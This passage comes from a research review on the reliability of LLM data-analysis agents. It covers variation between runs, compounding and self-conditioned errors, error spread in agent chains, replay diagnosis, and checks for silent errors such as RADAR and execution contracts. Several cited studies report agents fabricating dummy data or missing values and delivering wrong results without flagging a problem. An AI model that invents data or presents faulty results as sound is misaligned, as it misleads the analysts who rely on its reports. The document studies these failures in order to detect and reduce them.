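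Much of the disagreement arose because different models consistently chose different measures, rather than by chance. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus 4.6 agent chose the variance ratio. Of 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 measured volume in shares. This reduced the interquartile range to 1.7 points, so someone who used only Codex would have concluded that the result was stable.

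The agents' estimates were often much further apart than their standard errors suggested. For four of the six hypotheses, the interquartile range was more than three times the typical standard error. Yet the agents tried fewer approaches than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human finance teams had chosen. The instructions asked for an average yearly change, which may have encouraged the agents to choose regression. Peer review among the agents barely changed the spread of their estimates.

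### Separating chance in the runs from chance in the data

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, directly measured how much randomness in the model adds to the ordinary uncertainty of a finite sample, which none of the experiments above did. The data were simulated, so the right answer was known. Each dataset contained 700 months of investment returns and eight possible predictors, at most one of which actually predicted returns. The agent had to decide whether it could forecast returns better than their historical average.

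Liu ran the agents three times on each of 40 datasets, half of which contained a real predictor. Differences between runs on the same dataset can only come from the agent, while differences between datasets also reflect chance, since a useless predictor sometimes looks good over 700 months of data.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three runs agreed, no real predictor | 80% | 85% | 70% |
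| All three runs agreed, real predictor | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| Share of variance between runs on the same data | 26% | 41% | 46% |

For a yes-or-no decision, the variance between runs is half the probability that two runs disagree. For Opus this is 0.12 / 2 = 0.06. The total variance of its decisions was about 0.23, so chance in the model contributed roughly a quarter and differences between datasets the rest. A conventional statistical test would have no variance between runs, because it returns the same answer for the same data. These estimates rest on only 40 datasets, but they show that even recent models can change their conclusion when nothing else changes. The much smaller Qwen3-32B was far less stable. Its three runs agreed on only 15% of the datasets with a real predictor.

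In a larger set of 110 simulated datasets with no real predictor, Opus falsely claimed that it could beat the average in 34%, Sol in 16% and Terra in 44%. A conventional test that accounted for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8%. Some false claims are unavoidable with any method. In about half of the 80 standard datasets without a real predictor, at least one candidate would have looked significant to an analyst who ignored how many were being tested. The agents' false-claim rates were higher than the conventional test's, which suggests that they often accepted such evidence. That is a lax standard rather than bad luck, so averaging more runs would not correct it.

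### Narrower tasks and fixed plans

Results can be steadier when the task leaves less to decide. In *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 50 tasks in single-cell biology, which measures molecules such as RNA in individual cells. Each task centred on one established analysis tool. Four models did each task three times, and the researchers scored how closely the output matched a reference script's. For the two best models, most task scores didn't change between runs, and the others changed by no more than 10%.

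The scores were steady but low. The best combination of model and agent software reached only about 0.4 out of 1. Some agents filtered the cells differently from the reference, which might be defensible, and others left out a necessary step or passed the wrong label to a function. A steady score doesn't prove that the results were the same, because two outputs can differ from each other and still be equally far from the reference. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

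In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) found better evidence that numerical results stay stable across repeated analyses and showed where the variation arose. Their agent analysed light from defects in diamond and silicon carbide crystals. It wrote a research plan, built a set of Python functions and then ran the analysis.

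The researchers asked for the plan 30 times and compared every pair of plans using the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both plans. Two plans that each propose five physical models and share four of them score 8/10, or 0.8. The average score was between 0.58 and 0.86, depending on the experiment, the language model and whether the comparison covered physical models or methods of analysis.

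They then kept one plan for each experiment and ran the analysis 35 times. In the diamond experiment, the interquartile range of every estimated quantity was less than 1.8% of its median. In the silicon carbide experiment it was below 0.06%, although a few runs gave very different values. Keeping the same plan therefore removed most of the variation. For the fainter of two light sources in the diamond, however, the estimates still tended to form two groups, perhaps because the signal was too weak to distinguish between them.

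These were measurements of physical systems with well-developed theories, and a fixed plan may help less in social science. The close agreement also depends on the plan. If the plan had left out the right physical model, all 35 runs could have agreed on a wrong one.

### Does the question cause the disagreement?

One could object that the fault lies in the request rather than the models. A request for "the trend in volume" has at least two correct answers, so a model that gives either one has answered correctly. On this view, the remedy is to word the request more precisely.

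Alizadeh and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the objection. They asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 published coefficients from an earlier study of immigration and social policy, with different amounts of information. Without the original code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the published results exactly. With the code, both agents reproduced all of them, apart from one misprint in the original table. The earlier study had not documented four choices about the sample and the model. For example, the income column contained the value 999,996, which meant that the person had not answered. Handling these choices differently changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. The agents reproduced the broad findings much more often. Given only the description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the coefficients,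 and Codex for 78%.

Bertran and colleagues got a similar result when they gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analysed the football data. The agents could depart from the method where they saw a reason, but their estimates clustered around the team's. Gao and Xiao's Claude and Codex agents found nearly the same median trend for measures with little ambiguity, such as quoted spread.

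Stating the question more precisely doesn't remove all the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate and still found that results varied widely. In Miao and colleagues' study, the gap between agents given opposing personas also persisted when every agent had to estimate the same quantity. Mistakes, such as invented results, are a separate problem because an ambiguous question doesn't excuse them.

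Partial instructions can also shift the disagreement to the choices they leave open. In a further experiment, Liu told the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, accounting for everything they had tried, but did not say which test to use.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, without the rule | 34% | 20% | 41% |
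| False claims, with the rule | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Real predictors found, without the rule | 74% | 59% | 71% |
| Real predictors found, with the rule | 45% | 6% | 15% |

The rule nearly eliminated false claims, but the models applied it very differently. Opus still found almost half of the real predictors, while Sol found almost none. The models now differed mainly in how many real predictors they missed, rather than in how often they made false claims.

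The objection is therefore largely right about forks, less so about chance and wrong about mistakes. Specifying every choice in advance is also hard, because an analyst may not know that a choice exists until two runs differ on it, and the full request would be almost as long as the program. The most useful details to include are those that caused large differences in these experiments: the exact quantity to estimate, the records to exclude, the treatment of missing values and duplicates, the use of logarithms, the method for standard errors and the rule for declaring support.

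Specifying an analytic choice in the prompt makes the runs agree, but the result depends just as much on that choice. If an analyst tells every agent to measure trading volume in shares, nearly all of them will report a decline, and a reader who sees only that result won't know that volume in dollars went up.

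## How an early error changes later results

Some programs in the New Brunswick task left out an input file, so every later step worked on incomplete data. The chance that such a mistake spoils the final result depends on how many steps the analysis has and whether anything corrects the mistake along the way.

### The compounding formula

Suppose an analysis has $n$ steps, each step is right with probability $p$, and nothing repairs a mistake. If the steps are independent, the whole analysis is right with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ gives the longest analysis that meets the target:

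$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ = 0.99 completes 69 steps without error about half the time, and one with $p$ = 0.999 completes 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the underlying formula, $p^n$ for $n$ steps, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tiny gains on short tasks can turn into large gains on long ones. But an analyst usually needs better than even odds, and for a 95% chance of a correct result, the same two models can complete only 5 and 51 steps.

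Fixing errors along the way makes a correct final result more likely. If each step has a 2% chance of error, the chance that all 20 steps are correct is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. If checks catch and fix four out of five errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.4% and the chance of a correct result rises to $0.996^{20}$, or about 92%.

That calculation assumes that checks never damage a correct step. If repair mends a share $r$ of errors but spoils a share $h$ of correct steps, the probability that a step ends up right is

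$$p' = p(1-h) + (1-p)r$$

In the example, if repair spoils 1% of correct steps, the chance of a correct result falls from 92% to 76%. Above about 1.6%, a correct result is less likely with repair than without it. This is a risk when a model reviews its own work. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), models that correct their reasoning without an outside signal, such as a test result, do not reliably become more accurate and can become less so.

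### A few hard steps

The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this with two puzzles. They gave the models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a separate request that contained only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had at most an 8% chance of error on any move. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two blocks of pieces, it made almost no errors on most moves, but once each block had 12 pieces, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 pieces per block.

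An average error rate hides this. Twenty steps with an average accuracy of 98% might include 19 that never fail and one that fails 40% of the time. The chance of a correct result is then 60% rather than 67%. Trying again may not help either, because on the hardest moves the models kept making the same mistake. (For the same reason, taking a vote at each step failed there.)

Data analysis probably has hard steps too, such as identifying reappointments in the New Brunswick task. An analyst with limited time should check these steps before rereading the code that loads a file or draws a plot.

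### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant during a task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was in carrying out simple instructions.

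Most models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. (A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.)

Accuracy could have declined because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained earlier errors. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This probably happens because language models learn to continue a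 text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Larger models were just as susceptible to their own earlier errors, but reasoning models were not. When Qwen3 models could write out their working before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the software removed their old working from the conversation. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, but this only works if later steps don't need the deleted material.

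Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when each task was tested separately, but had difficulty when they also had to keep a running total. This is a harsh test for data analysis, because an analysis agent can leave the total to Python. But agents also have to keep track of which files they have cleaned and which assumptions they have made, and much of this information exists only in the conversation.

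Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures and subjectively estimated that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping task and 48% on a simulated household task resembled self-conditioning. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a simple form of the problem, in which agents built on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail.

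### Reasoning models are not immune

Later work casts doubt on whether reasoning solves the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution, told them to verify it, and asked for a new one. The table shows accuracy on 13 of the harder questions from a 2025 mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
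| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

The effect on the two strongest models was small, and on some other sets of questions they lost no accuracy. The weaker models, including Qwen3, usually lost a lot, although Qwen3's reasoning versions had been unaffected in the running-total task. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In an arithmetic puzzle, the solutions they wrote after seeing a wrong draft were also closer to it in structure than the solutions they wrote without one.

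The two results are compatible. A wrong running total is only a number, and the next turn requires the same simple operation whether or not the total is correct, whereas a wrong draft contains a line of reasoning about the problem the model has to solve. An analysis agent's conversation is more like the second case, since its earlier code and conclusions stay in its context while it works on the next step.

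A model may fail on a problem it usually solves if the conversation already contains wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's normal success rate on a problem barely predicted its success after two wrong answers (correlation 0.13). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

Whether a model corrects an error also depends on who appears to have made it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical words as a message from a user or a tool. The models then explicitly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

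An analyst who finds a mistake may therefore do better to open a new conversation with the corrected table than to try to correct the agent in the old one. But removing too much context can also cause failures. When Pushkin and Abbé isolated every move in Checkers Jumping, past errors could no longer mislead the model, but the model also couldn't detect them. With 13 pieces in each block, o4-mini never finished the puzzle this way. It succeeded in 76% of runs when it planned eight moves ahead at uncertain points, which gave it a chance to detect dead ends.

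### What can happen to an error

Many mistakes never reach the final result. Take an invented sales report in which the customer table lists some customers twice. Joining it to the orders duplicates those customers' orders, so revenue appears to be $1.05 million when it is really $1 million, the same as last year. Four things can happen next:

- The error stops the run, because the next step requires unique order numbers and raises an exception.
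- A later step repairs it, perhaps by removing duplicate orders as a matter of routine.
- The result absorbs it. If the question is which order was the largest, counting some orders twice makes no difference.
- It reaches the output. One step calculates growth of 5%, and the next writes that a marketing campaign has paid off.

If a faulty join duplicates rows and the summary shows only the resulting growth figure, anyone who uses that figure in a forecast will treat it as a fact. The same join can badly distort some results without affecting others, so an intermediate table that was good enough for one report may not be good enough for the next.

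An agent can also turn a visible failure into a silent error. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) sorts failed runs into categories that include a missing intermediate file and the creation of dummy data. A missing file normally stops a program, but if the agent responds by making up data, the program runs to the end and produces wrong results without an error message.

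### Planted errors in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that write about companies' accounts. A researcher extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks that the text is consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output. In one example, the researcher records a cost of $63.1 billion as $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply chains, and the reviewer approves the report.

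Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher agent's output, typically changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40%. With no checks between agents, 60.7% of these errors were still in the final report. They also asked GPT-4o, without access to the filings, to look for suspicious claims at each stage. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's.

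The researchers conclude that errors become harder to detect as they turn into calculations and then prose. This is plausible, but the decline in detection overstates the effect, because many of the errors had already dropped out of the text and a judge could not have flagged them.

Singh and Pawar also model the chain as a series of states, with an automatic check at each of the three handovers. The shares of errors that escaped the checks were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, so the model predicts that

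$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 = 10.6\%$$

of errors survive. The measured figure was 16.2%, which they attribute to numbers that the checks missed because an agent had rewritten them in another format.

I don't have much confidence in the model, even though the two figures are fairly close. Multiplying the escape rates assumes that the second check is as likely to catch an error the first check missed as any other error. But 24.6% of errors got past the first check and 23.1% got past all three, so the later checks caught almost no new errors. Some of the errors that escaped later disappeared by themselves. The 89.3% is also misleading. It appears to be a share of all 346 errors, and about three quarters of those had already gone from the text by the last check.

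The task resembles the last part of a data analysis, where an agent describes results in words. It is less like the earlier parts, where a program passes a table to the next step without rewording it and the original data are still available. Planted errors may also behave differently from a model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models learned to correct errors researchers had inserted but did not reliably correct their own.

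### Chains that reduce errors

Agents in other chains appear to correct more claims than they make worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three agents take turns revising an answer about a general topic, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. In chains of three, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the last. From one agent to the next, agents corrected 35% of claims, weakened 19%, preserved errors in 21%, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In about 4% of cases, they introduced an error into a correct claim. Overall factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77.

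Part of the improvement comes from the choice of models. The averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always went last in the chains of three, so the fall in the score could simply mean that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, below the 0.42 it scored when it went first, so revision probably helps somewhat.

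The contrast with the financial reports makes sense, because every agent in these chains saw the original question and could draw on its own knowledge of photosynthesis, while the writer of a financial report has no independent way of knowing what a company's costs were. Correcting an error requires a second source of information, which in data analysis is usually the raw data.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies chains in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on it and a critic reviews it. It concludes that most failures start with the planner. When GPT-4o was the planner, it got 213 of 526 exam questions (40%) wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7% wrong.

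But later agents must have corrected at least 129 of the planner's 213 mistakes, because the two chains that began with GPT-4o gave only 84 wrong final answers on those questions. Barrak's rule also blames the planner whenever the planner and the executor are both wrong and nobody corrects them, even if the executor would have made the same mistake alone. And these were multiple-choice questions, which each agent could answer from scratch, whereas a regression step can't reconstruct a file that an earlier step failed to load.

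ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project, is a closer parallel to data analysis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from inherited code. The errors are in the files, as they would be with a badly cleaned dataset, so clearing the conversation would not remove them.

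How far an error will spread may be predictable. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run each question through a multi-agent system twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. If one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on half, 40% should reach the end. The full method repeats this calculation for several kinds of error and adds up the effects along parallel routes. Its predictions of how strongly different systems would react had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The tests covered question answering, and the scores measure changes in content rather than the probability of a wrong answer.

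### Finding the decisive step

An error often becomes visible only in a later step than the one that caused it. A strange regression slope, for example, may come from a join four steps earlier. Reading the trace is an unreliable way to find the source. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best language-model judges are about 14% accurate on a benchmark for identifying the step that caused a failure. A better method is to correct one intermediate result, rerun the later steps and check whether the final result changes.

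An analyst can find the faulty step in a saved script by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, as with a script whose output varies. Suppose a script with 16 steps gives a wrong total because of one faulty step. The analyst replaces the output of step 8 with a correct table and runs steps 9 to 16. If the total is now right, the faulty step is among the first eight; otherwise, it is among the last eight. Four such tests are enough to find it. If several steps are faulty, the search finds the last of them, which the analyst can fix before searching again.

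Getting a correct table is difficult and may mean working through a small sample by hand. When two runs disagree and nobody knows which is right, the analyst can swap their intermediate tables instead. Suppose one run produced a slope of +0.5 and the other −1.35. If the second run's regression code returns +0.5 when given the first run's table, the disagreement arose during data preparation, though the swap doesn't show which table is correct.

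Replaying an agent is harder because it chooses new steps after the correction and may succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare each correction with a placebo. They restore the situation just before the chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, and subtract:

$$\text{effect} = \text{success rate with the correction} - \text{success rate with the original action}$$

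Testing whether a step caused a failure requires a placebo, a restart from that step with nothing changed, because some failed runs succeed when repeated. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If an agent had a 27.7% chance of recovering anyway, five useless replacements would produce at least one success 80% of the time, and this method would wrongly attribute the failure to that step.

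Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failures in a simulated online shop. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, although its lead over the others was not statistically significant. In one run of 44 steps, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different corrections:

| Correction | Success with correction | Success with placebo | Effect |
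|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up an overlooked order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Change the refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Correcting a run can evidently help at more than one step, and the most effective step to correct may not be the one where the error began. With only five continuations, a result of 3 against 0 could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17), so the 60-point difference is much weaker evidence for step 34 than it appears.

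Replay can also fail because the restored state differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in runs of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. At a 20% failure rate, the restored copies behaved differently from the original run at 20 of the 24 points, even though the saved states looked identical and every process had started from the same seed. The copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. The saved state lacked the current position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed every difference.

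Before testing a correction, the analyst should restore the run and check that, unchanged, it continues as the original did. If a hosted model makes an exact match impossible, the analyst has to compare success rates over several continuations instead. The correction must cover both the saved table and the agent's description of it in the conversation. If the analyst changes only the description, the next step will still load the faulty file.

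## Finding silent errors and checking intermediate steps

Someone has to notice an error before they can trace it, and a silent error causes no crash or warning. Suppose a shop took 100 orders of $50 each, for a revenue of $5,000. To split this by payment method, a program joins the orders to a table of payments. Customers paid for ten of the orders in two instalments, so each of those orders appears twice in the joined table. The program adds up the order amounts, gets $5,500 and finishes normally.

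Counting the rows before and after the join exposes the mistake:

```python
merged = orders.merge(payments, on="order_id")
assert len(merged) == len(orders)   # 110 rows against 100, so the program stops
revenue = merged["order_amount"].sum()
```

The second line is a check, meaning a test of an intermediate step that can stop or flag the run. It takes a fraction of a second and turns a silent error into an ordinary error message that an agent or analyst can act on.

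### How often wrong results look normal

*Fail Loudly* counted silent errors in the work of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: KramaBench, which asks questions about large, mixed collections of files; DA-Code, which covers data cleaning, machine learning and exploration; and DABStep, which uses financial data. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem. DS-STAR already has a model review its plans and results as it works, so this kind of review evidently misses many silent errors.

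The researchers sorted the silent errors into five kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of error | Example in a sales analysis |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | The program includes cancelled orders |
| Wrong transformation | A join duplicates orders paid in instalments |
| Wrong calculation | The program averages 12 monthly averages instead of averaging all orders |
| Wrong output | The question asks for a customer's name and the answer gives an ID number |
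| Fabricated or unsupported data | The agent makes up a missing exchange rate |

Wrong scope was the most common kind of silent error, affecting 17.6% of the results DS-STAR delivered. Wrong transformations affected 12.4%. The true figures may be higher because the audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it missed any silent errors in runs that earned partial credit.

Large studies of generated code often leave out silent errors. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. They excluded programs that ran but gave wrong output, because recognising those requires knowing what the program was supposed to do. Each check on an analysis also needs something to compare the result with, such as an earlier row count, a known total or a list of the values that a column can contain.

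### How RADAR checks each operation

*Fail Loudly* also introduces RADAR, a program that sits between an agent and its data and carries out the operations the agent requests. It works as follows:

1. RADAR profiles every file before any question arrives. It records the columns, sample values and exact location of the data, such as a sheet in a workbook, and whether it read the whole file or only part of it.
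2. When a question arrives, a model lists the pieces of information needed to answer it. RADAR finds matching files and passages and gives them to the agent, along with a note of what it left out.
3. The agent works through eight types of operation, including Scan (load a table), Probe (list a column's values), Query (run a database query) and Answer. A query has to name its input tables and its output. RADAR records the columns and row count of each result.
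4. Before running a query, RADAR compares it with these records and rejects it if they contradict it.
5. After a suspicious result, RADAR sends the agent a diagnosis. If a query returns no rows, for example, RADAR looks up the values and join keys involved. An empty result can be correct, so the agent decides whether to keep it.

RADAR rejects a filter value only if it has complete evidence that the value isn't in the column. For example, an agent might filter a table with `country = 'United States'`. If a Probe has listed every value in the column and found only "USA" and "Canada", the filter can't match any rows, so RADAR rejects it. If RADAR has seen only the first rows of the table, "United States" might appear further down, so RADAR lets the query run.

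The list counts as complete only if it contains as many different values as the column does and that number is below a set limit. This keeps false alarms rare, but it also excludes from the check any column with thousands of different values, such as customer names, where spelling mistakes are likely.

Another RADAR rule blocks any join that doesn't specify which rows belong together, until the agent adds a pairing condition or confirms that all combinations are intended. In the example of the 25-row table at the start of this report, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without a pairing condition, so the database paired each row of one ranking with every row of the other. After RADAR blocked the join, the agent paired the entries by rank.

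The same rule would not stop the join in the shop example, because that join has a pairing condition, the order number. RADAR's record would show 110 rows, but the agent would have to notice that the number was wrong.

### What RADAR caught and what it missed

The table compares RADAR with DS-STAR when both used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
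| Runs that delivered nothing | 84 | 24 |
| Wrong scope, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| KramaBench score | 48.4% | 72.3% |
| DA-Code score | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| DABStep accuracy, hard tasks | 22.8% | 47.1% |
| DABStep accuracy, easy tasks | 86.1% | 80.6% |

RADAR made 116 fewer silent errors, and these percentages imply that wrong transformations account for roughly 80 of that reduction. Errors of scope hardly fell and made up more than half of the 289 silent errors that remained. This is to be expected from checks of this type, because a row count can expose a bad join but can't show whether to include cancelled orders, which depends on what the person asking wants to know.

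Showing the agent the right data before it began prevented more silent errors than checking its operations afterwards. When the researchers switched off the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead withheld the evidence that RADAR gathers at the start, leaving the agent with only basic information about the files, silent errors rose to 409. On DABStep, however, removing the checks lowered the score slightly more than withholding the evidence did (10.2 points against 8.2).

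The 5.5-point loss on easy DABStep tasks may be due to chance, since it is a difference of only four tasks out of 72. If the loss is real, one possible cause is that the extra feedback sometimes disrupts work that was going well.

Even with its checks, RADAR was faster and cheaper than DS-STAR on KramaBench. It took 89 seconds per task, compared with 307 for DS-STAR, and cost $1.16 for all 104 tasks, compared with $3.47. Still, 28% of the results that RADAR delivered contained a silent error. The benchmarks are hard and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is not a leading model, but switching to GPT-5.6 Luna raised RADAR's KramaBench score by only 1.5 points.

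### Right answers from wrong computations

A program can also contain an error and still produce the right number. Suppose ten other orders in the shop example have no payment yet. The join drops them, while the ten orders paid in instalments still appear twice. The joined table has 100 rows, so checking the row count does not reveal the error, and the total is $5,000. The total is correct only because every order cost the same, and the figures for individual customers are wrong.

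Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, argue that a grader should examine the computation as well as the answer. They say a computation has trace integrity if its record meets seven conditions:

- it states the choices that the answer depends on, such as filters and time periods;
- it includes a query or program that someone can run;
- it uses only tables and columns that exist;
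- its operations match the request, so that an average doesn't become a sum;
- it gives the same result when run again on the same data;
- it supports the answer that the agent reported;
- a reviewer can inspect it.

The agent writes an execution contract, a short structured record of what it intends to compute. For the question "Which region had the highest revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts?", the contract lists the tables, the column that joins them, the two conditions on customers, the dates, and the two quantities to divide. Software can then check that the query contains the filter that excludes trial accounts, and a manager who can't read database code can check that the contract describes the right question.

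Dutta and Moharir tested the idea on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every question under three prompts: one for writing the query directly, one for writing a summary of the operations first, and one for writing a contract first. An automatic checker compared the structure of each query with that of a reference query. The table gives the number of questions in each group, calculated from the published rates.

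| Prompt | Right answer, query passed | Right answer, query failed | Wrong answer, query passed | Wrong answer, query failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query directly | 9 | 11 | 30 | 50 |
| Summary first | 9 | 13 | 34 | 44 |
| Contract first | 13 | 11 | 27 | 49 |

The share of right answers with a failed query was 55.0% (of 20), 59.1% (of 22) and, for the contract prompt, 45.8% (of 24). With so few answers, the 95% interval for the contract prompt runs from 25.6% to 67.2%, so the experiment can't show that contracts help.

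The checker is also unreliable. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that it may mark a correct query as wrong if it is written differently from the reference. Some of the reference queries are probably wrong too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread errors in BIRD Mini-Dev, and *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 examples in the larger set from which Mini-Dev was selected. Most often, only the reference query needed correcting.

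More worryingly, 91 of the 122 queries that passed the checker gave a wrong answer. Answers were right for 25% of the queries that passed and 20% of those that failed, so passing the checker barely predicted a correct answer. Ambiguous questions may explain some of this. The experiment shows that right answers can come from queries that don't match the request, but someone would have to read the 35 suspect queries to find out whether this happens about half the time.

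Contracts may still be worth writing for human reviewers. Dutta and Moharir recommend that the agent write the contract before it sees any values from the data, so it can't adjust the plan to suit the result. They did not test this advice.

### Tools that ignore part of a request

Sometimes the agent's code is fine and the error comes from a service that supplies the data. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases and found at least one fault in 11 of them. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. Some cut long lists short without warning, or dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. The responses were well formed and included a success code.

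Nothing in a response like this reveals the fault, but two extra requests can. For any two conditions A and B, the counts should satisfy

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a catalogue contains 150 human tissue samples, of which 40 are from the liver. The number of liver samples (40) and the number of other samples (110) should add up to the total. If the database ignores the condition about the liver, it returns 150 for both counts, which add up to 300 instead of 150. A rule that holds for every correct response, like this one, is called an invariant. The analyst can use it without knowing the right answer.

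Dip and colleagues then tested what agents do with this information. Seven open-weight models had to count records in a catalogue whose server gave wrong counts. The table shows how they answered.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong count | Correct count | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| A second model sees the check and advises the agent | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% |
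| The agent gets a warning and permission not to answer | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| The software withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

A warning without the permission still left 70.1% of answers wrong. Many of the agents mentioned the warning and reported less confidence, but the agents still gave the number. Permission helped some models much more than others, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%. Among newer models, a warning cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but left them at 63.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Withholding the count brought wrong answers below 2% for both models.

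Withholding answers prevents errors but rarely leads to correct answers. If a quarter of requests encountered a fault, an agent with this protection would answer 67% of its tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, the agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% of them wrong. The better choice depends on whether a missing number does more harm than a wrong one.

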